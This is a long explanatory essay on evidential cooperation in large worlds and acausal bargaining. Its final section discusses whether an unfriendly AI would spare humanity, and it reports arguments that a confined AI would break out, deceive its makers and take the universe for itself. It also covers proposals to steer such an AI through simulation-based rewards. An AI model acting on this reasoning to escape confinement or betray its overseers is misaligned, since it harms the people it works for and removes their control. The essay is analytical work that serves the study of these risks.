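Despite the common objection, weak correlation with strangers is therefore no obstacle to cooperation if there are enough of them, unless your correlation with those who share your values is much stronger. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that it plausibly is, at least for humans and early AIs and probably for superintelligences too. One reason to expect this is that agents with the same values will make nearly the same calculations about whether cooperating is worthwhile. Nguyen and Aldred call the ratio of the weaker correlation to the stronger "highly contested" and take no joint position, though Nguyen personally thinks it is high enough for cooperation. Nobody has measured it,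 which seems to me the best reason to doubt that the argument should change what anyone does.

If you cooperate, that could also make some agents less likely to cooperate. Oesterheld replied that a group can contain only a limited amount of negative correlation overall. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing. In a large group, the average correlation between pairs can therefore be strongly positive but only very slightly negative.

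### The change of name and the later literature

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* (2017), a reading list with entries up to 2025, titles from 2017 and 2018 refer to "multiverse-wide superrationality" or "MSR", and those from 2023 onwards to "ECL", short for "evidential cooperation in large worlds". The new name is more accurate in replacing "multiverse-wide" with "large worlds", since the argument never needed more than one universe. But "evidential" is arguably less accurate than "superrationality", because Oesterheld meant his argument to work under most non-causal decision theories, including timeless and updateless decision theory.

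Work from 2023 includes Treutlein's mathematical model and eight posts by Lukas Finnveden, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, he explores what would follow from the idea in Oesterheld's report. Two of his other posts are about asymmetric cases, in which the agents face different choices, and another is about whether our choices are analogous to those of AIs.

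Asymmetry is a problem because agents who reason alike can be sure of doing the same thing only if they are in the same position. Oesterheld illustrated this with three players who can send each other cake:

| | Taste | Starts with | After one possible exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | Vanilla worth twice as much as strawberry | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla |
| **Player 2** | Strawberry worth four times as much as vanilla | 3 vanilla | 1 strawberry |
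| **Player 3** | Both worth the same | 1 strawberry | 2 vanilla |

If each player's less preferred cake is worth 1, player 1 goes from 3 to 5, player 2 from 3 to 4, and player 3 from 1 to 2. But infinitely many other divisions would also benefit everyone. You can know that the others think as you do and still not know how much vanilla to expect in return for your strawberry.

Chi and Aldred consider a simpler asymmetric case, in which the amounts are fixed but no two agents can help each other. Agent A can take $1 or give B $4, B can take $1 or give C $5, and C can take $2 or give A $7. They suggest that each agent should think of its options as "keep" and "give". If all three do this and reason alike, they will all give, and A, B and C will get $7, $4 and $5 instead of $1, $1 and $2. The weak point is that the agents must all settle on the same description of what they are doing. For real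 civilizations, they propose the more abstract choice of whether to commit to cooperating with others who reason this way.

Research on the subject has always involved few people. The current version of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* says that ECL is not one of the organization's research priorities.

### Specialization between universes

The recent post *Universes can specialize* applies the economic principle of comparative advantage to cooperation between universes. Each universe should make the goods for which it gives up the least of other goods, compared with other universes. People sometimes summarize this, not quite accurately, as each universe making whatever it can make with the fewest resources.

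The post has no worked example that I can improve on with real figures, so take two imaginary universes with 100 galaxies each. Those in charge of the first want only widgets, and those in charge of the second want only gadgets:

| | Widgets per galaxy | Gadgets per galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| **First universe** | 10 | 10 |
| **Second universe** | 6 | 2 |

If each universe works for itself, there will be 1,000 widgets and 200 gadgets. The first universe is better at making both goods, but the second should make widgets because it gives up only a third of a gadget for each one, while the first gives up a whole gadget. If the second makes 600 widgets and the first divides its galaxies equally between the two goods, there will be 1,100 widgets and 500 gadgets, so both sides gain.

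This matters because neither side in the example has diminishing returns, and without diminishing returns, Nesov's paperclip AI and friendly AI could not both gain from a trade. Differences between universes let both sides gain anyway. The post suggests that some universes aren't even made of atoms, so the differences could be enormous. They don't settle the terms, however, because both sides gain as long as the first universe uses between 40 and 80 of its galaxies for widgets.

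The method in *Universes can specialize* is closer to older accounts of acausal trade than to Oesterheld's. A technologically mature civilization simulates other universes, which nobody can do today, to find out what everyone values and what to produce.

### The causal theorist's objection, and who shares it

A causal decision theorist can accept that the universe is full of similar agents and still refuse to cooperate with them, because actions here don't affect them. Oesterheld thought a weaker version of his argument might still apply to causal decision theorists. If you expect someone to copy you tonight, you have an ordinary causal reason to commit now to cooperating, because your copies will inherit the commitment. Under Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, near-copies of you come into existence all the time. But the commitment has no effect on aliens, so it covers only a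 small part of the cooperation he proposed.

He also suggested that causal decision theorists should allow for being wrong. Suppose you give evidential decision theory a 5% chance of being correct, and by its standards you can gain 10,000 units of value by giving up 1. The expected gain is 500 units. This assumes that you can compare gains under the two theories on a single scale, and it means you would act on a theory you reject whenever the gains under it are large enough. A committed causal theorist can reasonably refuse to calculate this way. No experiment would settle the disagreement, because if you and your copy both cooperate and win, the causal theorist will say that you would have won more by defecting.

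Most philosophers who take a side on Newcomb's problem favour taking two boxes, as causal decision theory recommends. In the survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers that Oesterheld cited, about 30% favoured two boxes and 20% favoured one, and specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour two. In their 2020 survey, the figures were about 39% and 31%. These results suggest that expertise alone won't lead most agents to accept the case for cooperating, but they don't refute that case, which allows for 99.99% of agents to be uncorrelated with you.

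Experiments with ordinary people are harder to interpret. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky sometimes told players in a prisoner's dilemma what the other player had chosen. According to figures Oesterheld quotes, 97% defected when they knew the other had defected, 84% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 63% when they didn't know. A selfish causal reasoner would defect every time. Someone who treats their own choice as evidence of the other player's might cooperate only while the other's choice is unknown, which fits the pattern. Kindness doesn't explain the pattern, because kind people would surely return a favour they knew about.

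The usual explanation is that people reason badly under uncertainty. A 2009 study by Fischer found that people cooperated more when they thought the other player was likely to make the same choice, but they may have made their own choice first and then assumed that others would do the same. Oesterheld was inclined to think that people have no strong intuitions of this kind in everyday life. If so, the decisions of anyone who takes his argument seriously are probably not much correlated with those of the average person.

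Oesterheld and several co-authors tested language models on Newcomb-like questions in 2024. The models' answers differed considerably, and those of the more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory. This is some evidence that better reasoners converge on that theory, but the models were also trained on a great deal of human writing on the subject. Their answers can also depend heavily on instructions, as Gemini 3 Pro's did in the later tests on Bostrom's cosmic host.

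### Unknown values and infinite populations

Even someone who accepts the decision theory may not know whom to help or how. Oesterheld replied that some steps, such as preparing future AIs to cooperate, don't require us to know what distant agents want. He also pointed out that we don't know how common our own values are. Other people on Earth hold different values that are about as widespread as yours, so you have no good reason to assume that yours are typical. This is a fair reply to anyone who would fall back on their own values, but it doesn't tell us what aliens want. He hoped that the study of evolution would give some clues, since nearly all aliens probably evolved or descend from something that did.

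ECL also requires that distant agents care about what happens here and that you care about what happens there. A commenter on *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* guessed that much of the scepticism about ECL comes from people who don't care much about distant events. A co-author agreed that ECL would have less bearing on what such people should do.

A large universe makes the argument for cooperation attractive, but if the universe is infinite, comparing the total value of different actions may not work. If there are infinitely many happy lives whatever you do, adding more leaves the total unchanged, even if infinitely many agents add some when you do. The problem is worse if every possible world exists, because then every possible choice occurs somewhere, and no action seems better than another. Oesterheld expected that a solution to these puzzles would preserve most conclusions from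 the finite case, but he didn't offer one. Counting the proportion of agents who cooperate instead of the total may not help, because in an infinite population that proportion can depend on the order in which you count them.

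## Models of acausal bargaining

Distant agents who are willing to cooperate still have to settle on the same deal. In the example based on Nesov's 2009 comments, a paperclip AI and a friendly AI would both gain from any deal that gave people between 1% and 19% of each world, but they can't discuss which share to choose. Each needs a rule that it can expect the other to use as well, and settling the terms of a trade this way is called acausal bargaining.

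### Three ways to divide ninety galaxies

The mathematician John Nash published the best-known rule in 1950. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the values that two parties get from a deal, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ their values at the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the achievable deal that makes (*x*₁ − *d*₁) × (*x*₂ − *d*₂) as large as possible.

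Suppose the two AIs can gain 90 galaxies by cooperating and nothing otherwise. The paperclip AI values galaxies in proportion to their number, and the friendly AI values them by the square root. If the paperclip AI gets *g* galaxies, the product is *g* × √(90 − *g*), which is largest when *g* is 60:

| Rule | Paperclip AI | Friendly AI | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 45 | 45 | 302 |
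| Nash | 60 | 30 | 329 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 55.6 | 34.4 | 326 |

If the split is equal, moving one galaxy to the paperclip AI raises its gain by 2.2% and lowers the friendly AI's by only 1.1%, so the product of their gains rises. When the paperclip AI has 60 galaxies and the friendly AI has 30, both changes are about 1.7%.

Nash derived his rule from conditions that a fair rule should arguably meet. No other deal should be able to make one party better off without making another worse off. Parties in identical positions should get the same, and the units in which each measures value should not matter. Removing a deal that nobody would have chosen should not change the outcome. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the last condition in 1975. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained, which is 61.8% in this example.

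Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* argues that distant agents are more likely to think of the Nash rule because economists have derived it from several sets of conditions and from models in which players take turns making offers. Treutlein acknowledges that this is a guess about what alien minds would find natural.

With more than two parties, the Nash solution can lie outside the core (the outcomes that no group can improve on by itself), so some parties may prefer a private arrangement. In one of Treutlein's examples, each of the first two players can produce 3 for itself, 2.5 for each of the pair, or 2 for everybody. The third can produce 3 for itself or 0.5 for each of the others. The Nash rule gives the first two players 4.33 each and the third 5.67. Because the third player has little to offer them, the first two could get more, 5 each, by cooperating only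 with each other.

### A deal with a partner in an impossible world

Wei Dai posed a harder question in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, posted by March 2012. In it, you wake up as a paperclip maximizer. Omega tells you that it calculated the millionth digit of pi and, because the digit is odd, put you in charge of a universe it made that can produce either 10<sup>10</sup> paperclips or 10<sup>20</sup> staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have put a staples maximizer in charge of a universe that could produce either 10<sup>20</sup> paperclips or 10<sup>10</sup> staples.

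A staples maximizer now asks you to hand over control. It points out that before you knew the digit, you would have wanted to agree to swap:

- Swap: 0.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> = 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> expected paperclips
- Keep control: 0.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> = 5 × 10<sup>9</sup> expected paperclips

This resembles the counterfactual mugging, but it depends on the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin flip. Unlike the coin flip, the digit couldn't have come out differently, so the world in which your partner would have repaid you is logically impossible. Dai asked how far such reasoning should go, and whether you should also honour the deal you would have made if you didn't know that 1 + 1 = 2.

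Nesov first answered that you should keep control, because both agents know the digit and the staples maximizer has nothing to offer. Dai replied by supposing that Omega had described the game earlier, when you couldn't yet calculate the digit, and had let you rewrite yourself. In that case, he argued, you would surely have turned yourself into an agent that hands over control. Nesov changed his mind more than once and finally said that he no longer knew how to make such decisions.

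Slepnev defended paying in the equivalent mugging by treating it as a bet. Suppose you are writing a program that will face Omega later. You can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to. If you would accept a bet with equal chances of winning $10,000 and losing $100, you should write the program to pay. Another reader objected that Omega will ask for money only if the digit is odd, so a request means the bet is already lost. Slepnev briefly thought this refuted his argument, then decided it didn't. A follow-up post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), restates the problem in this form, with the caveat that it is "very speculative and probably confused". *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes a series of attempts at a variant, the last of which seemed to work.

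One reader suggested an argument that doesn't rely on the impossible world. If the universe is large, similar games are probably taking place elsewhere, with the staples maximizer in charge in about half of them. You could give up control here for the sake of paperclips that those agents will actually make. This turns the problem into ordinary cooperation with distant agents, but it doesn't help if the game happens only once.

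The puzzle matters for bargaining because distant agents learn about each other mainly by calculation. As they calculate more, they find out which of them is in the stronger position, and the stronger one then has less reason to share. Dai gave a more familiar example of two people building an AI together. They can decide now how much weight the AI will give each person's goals, or let it bargain for them once it knows how easily it can achieve those goals. The choice may favour one of them, but they have to make it before they know which.

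### Armstrong's rooms

Armstrong wrote a series of posts on acausal trade in May and June 2017 because he had never really understood the idea. He imagined agents in separate rooms. Each can act only in its own room and has to guess which agents are in the others. To keep the model simple, he left out infinite universes and assumed that traders divide the gains equally.

Suppose there is one other room, and helping its occupant becomes steadily harder. Once you have raised its utility by *x*, each further unit costs you *x*, so raising it by a total of *g* costs *g*²/2. The other agent is in the same position. If *q* is the probability that it exists, every unit you give goes with a unit that you receive with probability *q*. You should therefore keep giving until the next unit costs *q*:

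- What you give: *q*
- What it costs you: *q*²/2
- What you expect to receive: *q* × *q* = *q*²
- Your expected gain: *q*² − *q*²/2 = *q*²/2

You gain 0.5 if the partner certainly exists, 0.125 if *q* is 0.5, and 0.005 if *q* is 0.1. Armstrong called this a "double decrease", because as *q* falls, the partner is less likely to exist and also gives less if it does.

Having many possible partners can compensate for the low chance that any one of them exists. If there are *n* possible partners, each with probability *q* of existing, and helping one makes it neither easier nor harder to help another, the expected gain is *nq*²/2. A thousand partners who each have a 10% chance of existing are worth 5 units, but at 1% each they are worth only 0.05. Armstrong concluded that much trade would probably require an enormous number of potential partners.

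The amount of trade also depends on what the agents value. Trade is easiest between agents whose goals barely compete. If one wants staples and another wants green things, both can make green staples. Armstrong thought agents that value the total amount of something everywhere would be easy to trade with, since anyone can make more of it. An agent that cares about an average is almost impossible to trade with, because extra copies may lower the average. Some goals suit only ordinary trade. For example, if an agent wants a network whose members all know each other's names, a stranger in another universe can't enlarge it.

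Some agents can also lose value when another agent elsewhere creates something they hate. According to Armstrong, only these agents can be extorted, although any agent can end up with a bad bargain. Two agents with directly opposed goals may have nothing to offer each other except to refrain from pursuing those goals.

Several things can prevent a trade even between compatible agents. They may fail to agree if they have different ideas of a fair division. An agent that accepts many kinds of division can join a larger network, but will probably gain less from each partner. Designers may also build AIs that refuse to trade acausally, which leaves the remaining agents with fewer partners and less reason to offer anything. Unusual agents face another obstacle because nobody elsewhere can learn that they exist. Armstrong thought that if every agent was unusual enough, there might be no acausal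 trade at all.

Armstrong also rejected deals supposedly made before the parties existed. Such a deal would have every possible agent promote a mixture of all possible values, in case it turned out to be a different agent. He compared this to insurance against never existing, which always comes too late because an agent knows from its first moment that it exists. By contrast, an agent can profit by changing itself before Omega tosses a coin. He allowed exceptions, including an agent that might be a simulation and a network strong enough to enforce the deal. He added that the deal is ordinary acausal trade if the other worlds are real and the agent cares about them.

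An updateless agent can reply that it judges its policy as if from ignorance, whether or not it was ever ignorant, so Armstrong's argument doesn't show that it would be irrational to keep the deal. The argument does show that an agent not already committed to judging policies this way has no selfish reason to start.

### Treutlein's game

Oesterheld's 2017 report called for a compromise between many agents' values but left the exact terms open. Treutlein first wrote his model of the problem in 2018 and revised it in 2023. A large number of players live in separate universes. Each has a type, which covers its values and circumstances, and has beliefs about how common the other types are. For a player of type *t*, the value of everybody's choices is:

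what it produces for itself + (*n* − 1) × the sum, over all types *t*′, of *p*(*t*′ | *t*) × what a player of type *t*′ produces for it

Here *n* is the number of players, and *p*(*t*′ | *t*) is the probability that a player of type *t* assigns to any other player being of type *t*′. If *n* is large, a player's production for itself hardly matters, so the outcome depends mostly on the second term, and therefore on the player's beliefs about the other players' types.

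Treutlein worked out how quickly the gains shrink when there are two types and each considers the other less common. His formulas give these gains from the Nash solution, compared with each type working only for itself:

| Probability that another player is of the other type | Value grows with the square root of resources | Value grows with the logarithm of a billion units |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
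| 25% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

The square-root column shows Armstrong's double decrease. The gains are larger and last longer in the logarithmic column, because value there levels off so quickly that a small share of somebody else's universe is worth a lot.

In one of the main results, the players must all maximize the same weighted sum of their values to avoid wasting possible gains. In Treutlein's example, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice's value is proportional to the total spent on her goals, while Bob's has diminishing returns to spending in each player's location. Under the Nash solution, Alice and Bob each spend 1.85 units on Bob's goals, and Bob spends his other 3.15 on Alice's. Both end up better off, even though Bob spends most of his resources on Alice's goals.

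Treutlein also showed that such a deal is stable for evidential reasoners. He used the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, in which each player's action is the best one given what it indicates about the others' actions. Any outcome that is at least as good for every type as working alone can be such an equilibrium. That includes the Nash solution, but also every other mutually beneficial deal, so two strangers can't use the theorem to choose among them.

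Oesterheld had suggested setting the weights by rescaling each agent's values so that they all vary by the same amount. Treutlein objected that this method can leave an agent worse off than having no deal. In his example, the method requires one agent to give up 1 unit so that another can gain 3, and the first agent gets nothing in return.

Even the disagreement point is uncertain. In another example, three players get 5, 5 and 15 if they each work alone. The first two can get 8 each by cooperating, but this reduces the third player's payoff to 5. No deal gives the first two at least 8 each and the third at least 15, so the third can't insist on the 15 it would get if nobody cooperated.

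Treutlein assumed a finite number of players who start from the same prior beliefs, add up value across universes, and can commit themselves permanently. Like Armstrong's rooms, his model shows the assumptions under which agents would reach an agreement, but it does not show that distant agents meet those assumptions. He called the shared prior unrealistic for cooperation between humans, and left open whether choosing the Nash solution is evidence that others will choose it.

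### Races to commit

An agent might try to avoid choosing a rule by committing to its own demand and leaving the other agent to adapt. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, but if both do this, they crash.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that agents who look only at expected consequences are bullies, who threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, who give in to credible threats. Such agents gain by committing before they learn what others have committed to. "Before" refers to the order in which an agent learns things, so a race doesn't require a shared clock or any contact. If distant agents are predicting your thoughts, you have a reason to commit before thinking very much.

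Kokotajlo gave the example of two AIs that resolve early on to punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash share, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky share. When they meet years later, they go to war. The disagreement can be small. In the division of 90 galaxies, if the paperclip AI insists on its Nash share of 60 and the friendly AI insists on its Kalai–Smorodinsky share of 34.4, they demand 94.4 in total and both get nothing.

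One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this. Kokotajlo replied that they might make the commitment before they were wise enough to foresee it, because waiting would put them at a disadvantage. He also wasn't reassured by the fact that people seldom carry out extreme threats, since an AI could bind itself just by changing its code. He wasn't certain that the problem was serious, but he later wrote that he was less sure than Yudkowsky that it has a good solution even in theory.

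Bargaining can fail even when neither agent is a bully. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains that uncertainty about the other side forces each agent to weigh a larger share against the risk of refusal. Suppose the other party will accept 40% with probability *p* and otherwise insists on half. Demanding 60% has an expected value of 0.6*p* and demanding half is worth 0.5, so the larger demand is better when *p* is above five sixths, though it still fails whenever the other party insists on half.

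Threats can also distort the Nash rule, because a player can gain by making the disagreement point worse for the other. Treutlein described a game in which each player gets 3 without an agreement. One player can threaten an action that would leave it with 2 and the other with −3. If they apply the Nash rule from that point, the threatener gets 4.75 and the victim gets 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would have had with no threat and no deal. (He prints the result as 5.5 and 2.75, which are the gains over the threat point.) This outcome is also a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein thought that rational agents should refuse to treat a threat as the starting point, and that threats should matter even less when nobody negotiates.

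### Conditional commitments and safe Pareto improvements

Some later proposals use commitments to prevent such failures. One would delay every commitment for a fixed time, after which whoever made it could confirm or withdraw it depending on what others had done. This could start new races, a risk noted in the proposal. The scheme also requires everyone to accept the same procedure, which strangers in separate universes can't arrange.

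Another approach, the safe Pareto improvement, does not assume that the parties will agree on what is fair. It is a change to their strategies that leaves nobody worse off, whatever the original strategies were, and makes somebody better off in at least one case. If *p* is a pair of strategies, *f* the change and *U* the parties' payoffs, then *U*(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *U*(*p*) for every *p*. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) applies this definition to programs that can respond to each other.

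The idea grew out of surrogate goals, which Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Suppose B threatens to destroy something worth 10 to A unless A gives in, and A refuses one time in five. A could adopt an extra goal, such as not wanting B to write down a certain number, and respond to threats against this goal as it would to the real threat. If writing the number is slightly easier for B than destroying something, B will switch to the harmless threat. A's expected loss from threats that B carries out then falls from 2 to nothing. But A still gives in as often as before, so surrogate goals limit the damage from threats without reducing their number.

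DiGiovanni and colleagues use renegotiation instead. Each program keeps its original demand, but if the demands conflict and both programs allow renegotiation, each proposes outcomes that would be better for both. In their main construction, neither program ends up worse off than if it had accepted the other's demand in full. In the clash over 90 galaxies, the paperclip AI would therefore get at least 55.6 and the friendly AI at least 30. At most 4.4 galaxies would be at stake, and the two would not have to agree on whose rule was right.

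DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, explains why agents might still reject such a scheme. If conflict becomes less harmful, each has a reason to demand more, much as an insured driver may take more risks. A partner might therefore take part only if doing so didn't encourage higher demands. Agents could also make incompatible commitments too early. For instance, two AIs could each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before checking what the other had done.

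A commenter on the agenda thought that intelligent agents would solve these problems by adopting a policy that makes threatening them unprofitable. DiGiovanni replied that such a policy deters only those who predict it. Someone who expected a different policy may already have committed to a threat. Refusing to give in to the AI in Roko's post has the same limitation.

Finding a safe improvement can be difficult even for a computer. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied three settings for such commitments. They found efficient methods for some versions of the problem but showed that others are NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

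Researchers have begun to test these ideas on language models. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) uses generated scenarios that specify a target, a threatener, a demand and the cost of carrying out the threat. In *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) plans tests for reasoning that would rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). As of April 2026, he had found models mostly poor at reasoning about the concept, even with a lot of explanation.

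These methods suit AIs on Earth better than distant civilizations, which can't verify each other's commitments.

### Norms instead of individual deals

In his 2023 essay *acausal normalcy*, Critch suggested that civilizations should spend less effort on one-to-one trades and more on working out which norms a great many others would also derive and support. He thought people had long been doing something like this and calling it moral philosophy. He used his proof that a group can cooperate without an endless regress as a model of beings who reflect on which norms to uphold and then uphold them.

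Critch expected such norms to include respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, fences and national borders. Under such a norm, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth or filling our part of the universe with copies of themselves, just as you should get someone's consent before entering their home. He considered this norm more likely to be universal than one about following fashion, because anyone can recognize a boundary and imagine others thinking about it. He didn't expect AIs to discover and obey such norms automatically, so he didn't offer the norms as a solution to AI safety.

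However, the proof shows only that a group with the right policy will do *x*, whatever *x* is, so it would work equally well for a norm that ignored boundaries. The case for boundaries depends on Critch's guess about what other minds find salient.

One commenter asked why civilizations wouldn't simply merge their values into a single utility function, as Dai had suggested in 2009. The commenter added that most participants might be AIs that had escaped their makers' control, which would make their norms even harder to predict. Critch replied that a merger already requires norms about who may join and how to combine their values. A participant could exaggerate its preferences to get more than its share. In the division of 90 galaxies, a rule that added the two values would give the paperclip AI all but a quarter of a galaxy. Nash's rule multiplies them instead, so neither side can gain by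 claiming that everything matters to it a thousand times as much.

Another commenter agreed that civilizations could probably work out such norms but doubted their relevance now, because people were building AI too carelessly for any existing cosmic norms to protect them. Critch agreed. Someone else questioned whether the result would be normal, since a civilization that took acausal norms seriously might devote most of its resources to them. A reader on the EA Forum suggested that the norms might favour the strong, because stronger civilizations have less need of others' cooperation.

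One commenter also disagreed with Critch's preference for reasoning over simulation, and thought civilizations would use both because each method probably has diminishing returns. Tom Davidson goes further in his undated post *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*. He argues that traders would want to know who gains power after a civilization builds advanced AI, what those people value, and whether they want to trade. They could learn this from a simulation of a world like ours, even if somebody had originally run it for entertainment.

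A comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* argues that an updateless policy helps an agent make the most of coordination that already exists, for example between its present and future selves, but doesn't create coordination between agents who have never thought about each other. This difficulty applies to both norms and individual deals.

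## The argument over whether an unfriendly AI would spare humanity

In 2009 Nesov imagined a paperclip maximizer that restores humanity so that friendly AIs in other possible worlds will make paperclips in return. By 2022 people often cited this kind of reasoning as a reason for hope. Will Eden, for example, suggested on Twitter that such an AI might leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons. Nate Soares of MIRI responded that year in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, and the argument has continued since.

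### Why Soares expected the AI to take everything

Soares thought people wrongly believed that theories such as UDT and FDT make agents friendly to each other. Agents that follow these theories cooperate only when doing so gets them more of what they want. He imagined Omicron, who, unlike Omega, fills both boxes whatever you are going to do. An agent that takes one box from Omega will take both from Omicron. It will also defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, much as PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. In Soares's view, people who build an unfriendly AI by accident are like the rock, because nothing they do depends on how the AI will treat them.

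Suppose instead that people keep the AI locked up and offer to release it in exchange for half the universe. Soares expected it to break out. Even if it couldn't, the deal would work only if people released the AI when this particular AI would keep its promise, and not otherwise. If they release it on a 50% guess, they will release traitors as readily as honest AIs, and a traitor gets twice as many paperclips by keeping the whole universe. Soares thought that anyone who could read an AI's mind well enough to rule out treachery could probably build a friendly AI instead.

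He also considered whether people could promise to reward simulated copies of the AI using part of whatever it gives them. If the AI gives people half the universe and they spend 1% of the universe on paperclips, it ends up with 0.51 of a universe instead of a whole one. He argued that threatening the copies would also fail, because agents that give in to threats attract more threats.

These are good arguments against hoping that humanity would get half the universe. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that they don't rule out a share of a millionth or a trillionth, which might be enough to keep people alive. Soares allowed that aliens might one day buy stored copies of human minds from the AI that had killed those people.

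### Payment from branches where people succeeded

One commenter on Soares's post suggested that people in other Everett branches could also bargain for humanity's survival. If they solve alignment (getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend), they could make paperclips in their branches in exchange for an unfriendly AI sparing humanity in ours.

Soares replied that the survivors might prefer to keep their resources, because one big universe is probably more than twice as much fun as two small ones. Another reader called this "astronomically wrong", because a tiny fraction of the universe would satisfy nearly everything the reader wanted. Shulman had raised the same question in 2010, and the answer largely determines whether anyone would give up resources in such a trade.

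Soares also pointed out that survivors wouldn't know whether the AIs in other branches wanted paperclips or giant gold obelisks. Rewarding a random sample of the possible AIs mostly solves this problem, as it did for Nelson's many possible rogue AIs.

His most serious objection was about how many branches humanity survives in. Being 20% confident that people will succeed is different from thinking that they succeed in 20% of branches, because the outcome may already be almost certain even though we don't know what it will be.

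### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, turned the suggestion into a detailed offer. If people build a friendly superintelligence and settle much of the universe, they should simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. When an unfriendly AI takes over one of these simulations, the simulators watch what it does. To earn a reward, the AI must prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival and change its own code so that it will leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years. It must make this change before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether its world is real.

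An AI that does all this gets ten real planets. One that harms people, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation, can expect at most a server to run on. A real AI that accepts this reasoning will commit itself to the same behavior, and will keep that commitment when it later concludes that nobody was simulating it.

Like Bostrom's anthropic capture, this proposal relies on the AI's doubt about where it is, but it also offers the AI a specific reward. The AI would gain ten planets if it is in such a simulation and lose one if it isn't. An AI that values each planet equally should therefore accept if it thinks the chance of being in one is above 1/11, or about 9%. Matolcsi acknowledged that the word "bamboozle" is misleading, since people in luckier worlds really would give the AI the promised planets.

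The people who had to give up the planets would no longer be in danger, a problem Nelson called a credibility gap. Matolcsi wanted to commit himself now because he feared that after a million years of safety, he would decide that ten planets were too much. Wei Dai replied that nothing people do today could bind them then. He compared the promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thought a rich adult might well keep such a vow if it took only a hundred-millionth of the money. Dai answered that people who could turn resources directly into what they ultimately value would feel the loss of that fraction much more.

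### What the payers would have to give

Suppose people succeed in a fraction *p* of branches and an unfriendly AI wins in the rest. If the AI gives up an amount *c* of resources to spare people, it loses *c* in a fraction 1 − *p* of branches. To make up for this, the survivors in each successful branch have to give at least *c*(1 − *p*)/*p*. This assumes that the AI values resources in proportion to their amount and cares equally about every branch.

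The cost could be just the planet, but Matolcsi thought that delay might matter more. An AI that could use the whole Earth as a factory would start spreading through space sooner. According to an estimate by Toby Ord that he cites, one year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. If other civilizations are expanding towards us, Matolcsi put the loss at no more than one part in 100 million. The table uses this higher figure:

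| Branches in which people succeed | Planets given to save one planet | Share of each survivor's universe given for a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10% | 9 | 9 in 100 million |
| 1% | 99 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 million | about 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | about 100 million | all of it |

The offer of ten planets therefore makes up for the loss of one if people succeed in at least 9% of branches and reward one simulated AI in each of those branches. Survivors could make the trade work at far worse odds by offering more, but not at the odds Soares had in mind. He wrote that if victory required 75 more even-odds quantum coincidences, survivors could barely get one star for the losers with everything they had. At those odds, they would have to give up 2<sup>75</sup>, or about 38 sextillion, stars for each star the losers received.

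Matolcsi and Greenblatt thought Soares couldn't believe in such odds and still consider his own work worthwhile. Greenblatt supposed that the risk of an AI takeover would be one in 10 billion higher if Soares had never been born. One quantum event could have prevented his birth, so a single event can change the odds by at least that much, which is far more than one part in 2<sup>75</sup>. Soares agreed that 75 events would very likely be enough if they started 50 years ago, early enough to change who was born, but he doubted they could save a doomed world if they started now.

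An earlier starting point also makes the trade harder in some ways. People in a branch that split off last year remember us, but nearly all of them may be dead too. Branches that split off centuries ago may include more survivors, but those survivors will care less about us and will have many other lost populations to consider. If they want to save a thousand equally common populations instead of one, they will have to give up a thousand times as much. Matolcsi replied that going further back also adds survivors who can contribute, so what matters is the ratio of surviving populations to lost ones.

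### Whether simulations add anything to a trade

Several readers thought the simulations were a distraction. The forum's administrator, Oliver Habryka, wrote that the core of the proposal was trade across the multiverse and that simulating the AI millions of times wouldn't work. Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that an AI that had won could also simulate its younger self, and that it would have far more resources for this than the few surviving humans, so it could run more simulations than they could.

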